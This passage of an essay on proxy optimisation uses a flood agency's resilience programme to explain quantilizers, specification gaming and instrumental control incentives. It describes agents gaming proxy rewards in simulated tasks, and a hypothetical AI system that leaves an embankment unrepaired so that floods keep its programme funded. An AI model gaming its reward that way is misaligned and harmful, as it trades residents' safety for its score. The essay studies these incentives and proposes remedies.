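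Stopping optimisation early can give up true reward as well as proxy reward. It also requires some idea of how far apart the proxy and the goal are, and for resilience that comes from seeing how people respond to hardship.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact way to cap optimisation, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. An ordinary optimiser chooses the action that scores highest. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, such as the actions people normally take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top share q, and picks one at random from that share. If q is 10%, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of ordinary behaviour.

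The earlier text generator from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* is a convenient test because its highest-scoring output is also its worst and makes up only 2% of what it ordinarily produces. A quantilizer applied to it would give the following results.

| Share of ordinary output it chooses from | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.55 | 0.74 |
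| Top 51% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Top 2% or less | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. True quality rises at first, while the quantilizer is mostly discarding mediocre output, then falls as the rare bad output makes up more of what remains. A designer who saw only the proxy column would choose the last row.

Taylor proves that a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose one in a thousand of the courses caseworkers ordinarily propose teaches residents to scoff at evacuation orders, and this course produces the toughest-sounding answers. An optimiser would choose it every time, whereas a quantilizer with q at 10% would choose it at most one time in a hundred.

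Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, turns this into a condition for when a quantilizer is worth using. Let k be the average harm that the score fails to record when people choose in the ordinary way. If the unrecorded effects can only be harmful, then

true result ≥ average score − k/q

If k is 0.1 points and q is 10%, the quantilizer's unrecorded harm averages at most 1 point. Ordinary planning loses 0.1 points to such harm, so the quantilizer is guaranteed to do better only if its courses raise the score by at least 0.9 points more than the average course does. If the unrecorded effects can be good or bad without limit, there is no guarantee, and imitating ordinary practice is safest.

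Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to get out of a valley but earned points for being far to the right, so a system trained to maximise points sat on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the optimiser fell over. In the third, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which cap optimisation, did better than the optimisers on all three tasks. But they were clearly better than plain imitation of human play only on the hopping task, with q at 1%, and somewhat worse on the other two.

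For the river agency, a quantilizer turns optimisation back into something like selection. The agency picks from courses that caseworkers already run, so old evidence about how people fared after those courses still applies. That evidence must be about courses, because even if high-scoring residents cope well, high-scoring courses may not help. And if leaflets full of approved answers are already common practice, the top tenth will include many of them.

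The cap also weakens with repetition. If the agency treats this year's chosen courses as next year's ordinary practice, the limit on how often any bad course can be chosen rises from 10 times its original frequency to 100 times and then 1,000 times. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the base distribution. Capped optimisation lets the agency go longer between checks, but the agency will need new checks if it updates its baseline this way every year.

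### Checking some people, some of the time

The agency raises the scores of all 10,000 residents, but to repeat the validation it needs to see only a sample of them in hardship, a few hundred if it uses a symptom score and more if it waits for diagnoses. Natural floods make quite a good audit because an instructor who doesn't know whose homes will flood cannot give those residents special coaching and neglect the rest. The sample will not be random, since low-lying streets flood more often and the instructors know this, but the agency can compare participants with non-participants from the same street.

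Checking need not go on indefinitely either, because only continual optimisation requires continual validation. The agency could instead develop a course, test it through one bad winter and then leave it alone. Instructors may still drift towards teaching the answers, so an occasional recheck is sensible, but a fixed course needs far fewer rechecks than one that an AI system rewrites every month.

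### Caused, allowed to continue, or already past

People could take the argument to show that someone must cause hardship, that someone must allow it to continue, or only that some hardship must have occurred. The case for each is very different.

It doesn't follow from the argument that anyone must *cause* hardship, so long as it occurs naturally and the agency can wait. The temptation to cause it arises with events too rare to wait for, such as a dam bursting at night. A simulation convincing enough to test someone's response to such an event would make them believe that they or others were in danger, and the fear and pressure would be real. By the definition of adversity used from the start, that is itself a hardship, though it may be brief and people may have agreed to it in advance.

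The case for *allowing hardship to continue* is stronger, but it applies only if the agency insists on optimising hard every year and on keeping its check up to date with floods it could have prevented. An embankment so good that no home ever flooded would remove that check, along with most of the agency's reason for wanting residents who cope well with floods. The harder cases are those where the agency can prevent small floods but not a catastrophic one. Small floods would then give researchers, and perhaps residents, useful practice. But they are certain to do damage, and their value as evidence about the catastrophe is doubtful, for the same reasons that a mild laboratory stressor is a doubtful guide to a war.

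It seems that some hardship must already have occurred, because every way around the argument relies on somebody's past misfortune, including reading a causal basis and using a quantilizer. An agency can accept this with a clear conscience, since using what people learned from a flood does not make the flood worse.

### A reason to leave the embankment alone

An agency can have a reason not to prevent floods even if it never causes one. Suppose the government will renew the resilience programme after three years only if researchers confirm that the score still predicts how people cope, and that this check requires 180 flooded residents. In ordinary years the river floods the homes of 300 residents, or 900 over the period. Repairing the embankment would cut this to 30 a year, or 90 in total, which would make the check impossible and end the programme. An AI system rewarded for keeping the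 programme going would therefore earn more reward by leaving the embankment unrepaired, even though the questionnaire exposes nobody to hardship and the government never asked for floods.

Researchers on AI incentives have a precise term for this. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it could do better by controlling it as a means to its reward. As Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain, one can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive is possible wherever a path runs from the system's action through the thing in question to the reward. Here the path is

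embankment → floods → validation → renewal

*Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that the diagram gives the right answer only if it includes every real causal link. An official who left out the arrow from floods to validation would conclude that the agency had no interest in floods. The arrow is easy to forget because the people who design the questionnaire probably work separately from those who maintain the embankment.

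### Taking the reason away

One remedy is *scoring that ignores exposure*. Farquhar and colleagues propose rewarding a system as if the sensitive part of the world were as it would have been under some default action. For the agency, the default might be routine maintenance, with 300 residents flooded each year. The government would then judge the programme as though 300 had flooded, whatever happened to the embankment, so the agency would be neither rewarded for neglecting it nor penalised for repairing it.

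This removes the system's incentive to cause floods but gives it no incentive to prevent them. It could still move money from maintenance to resilience classes and let the embankment crumble as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, as with a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. An embankment does not meet this condition, because it fails if people stop maintaining it. They also show that experiments generally cannot determine the quantities the method requires beyond a single time step, so someone would need a trustworthy model of what the river would have done.

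Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for things that are hard to judge as good or bad, such as a person's political beliefs. Floods are easy to judge, so the government can also subtract points from the system's score for each resident flooded. If renewal is worth 100 points to the system and repair spares 810 residents over three years, the system will favour repair as long as the penalty is more than about 0.12 points per flooded resident, leaving aside the price of the repair. The penalty should be far higher than that. The danger is that someone will leave it out because another department handles floods.

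A second remedy is *separate control of validation*. A university or health ministry could check the questionnaire with data from many rivers, without giving the agency or its AI system a say in the sample. One embankment would then hardly affect whether a check was possible. But separation does not help if the agency still loses its money when too few people are flooded, so the government should also decide in advance that a missing check does not count against the programme. This gives the agency a reason to avoid being checked. It might respond by preventing floods, which would be welcome, but it might also withhold addresses from the researchers. Giving the researchers their own access to flood records solves that problem.

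The third remedy is to use the proxy *only to monitor*. The agency would publish the average score and investigate sudden falls, but nobody's pay, place or budget would depend on it. Sun and Schwitzgebel recommend similar restraint with measures of moral character. They warn that people will find ways to exploit any such measure unless it relies entirely on something nobody can fake. They also consider these measures more promising for drawing conclusions about groups than for making high-stakes decisions about individuals.

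Monitoring the score without trying to raise it weakens the argument, because it avoids the damage that optimisation does to the link between the score and resilience. Old flood data then stay informative for longer, and the agency doesn't need new floods to keep a programme going. The government would have to drop its order to raise the score in three years. It could instead set targets for things that protect people whatever their character, such as the height of the embankment, the speed of flood warnings and the share of households with insurance. Some of these can be gamed too, but an inspector can measure an embankment without waiting for a flood.
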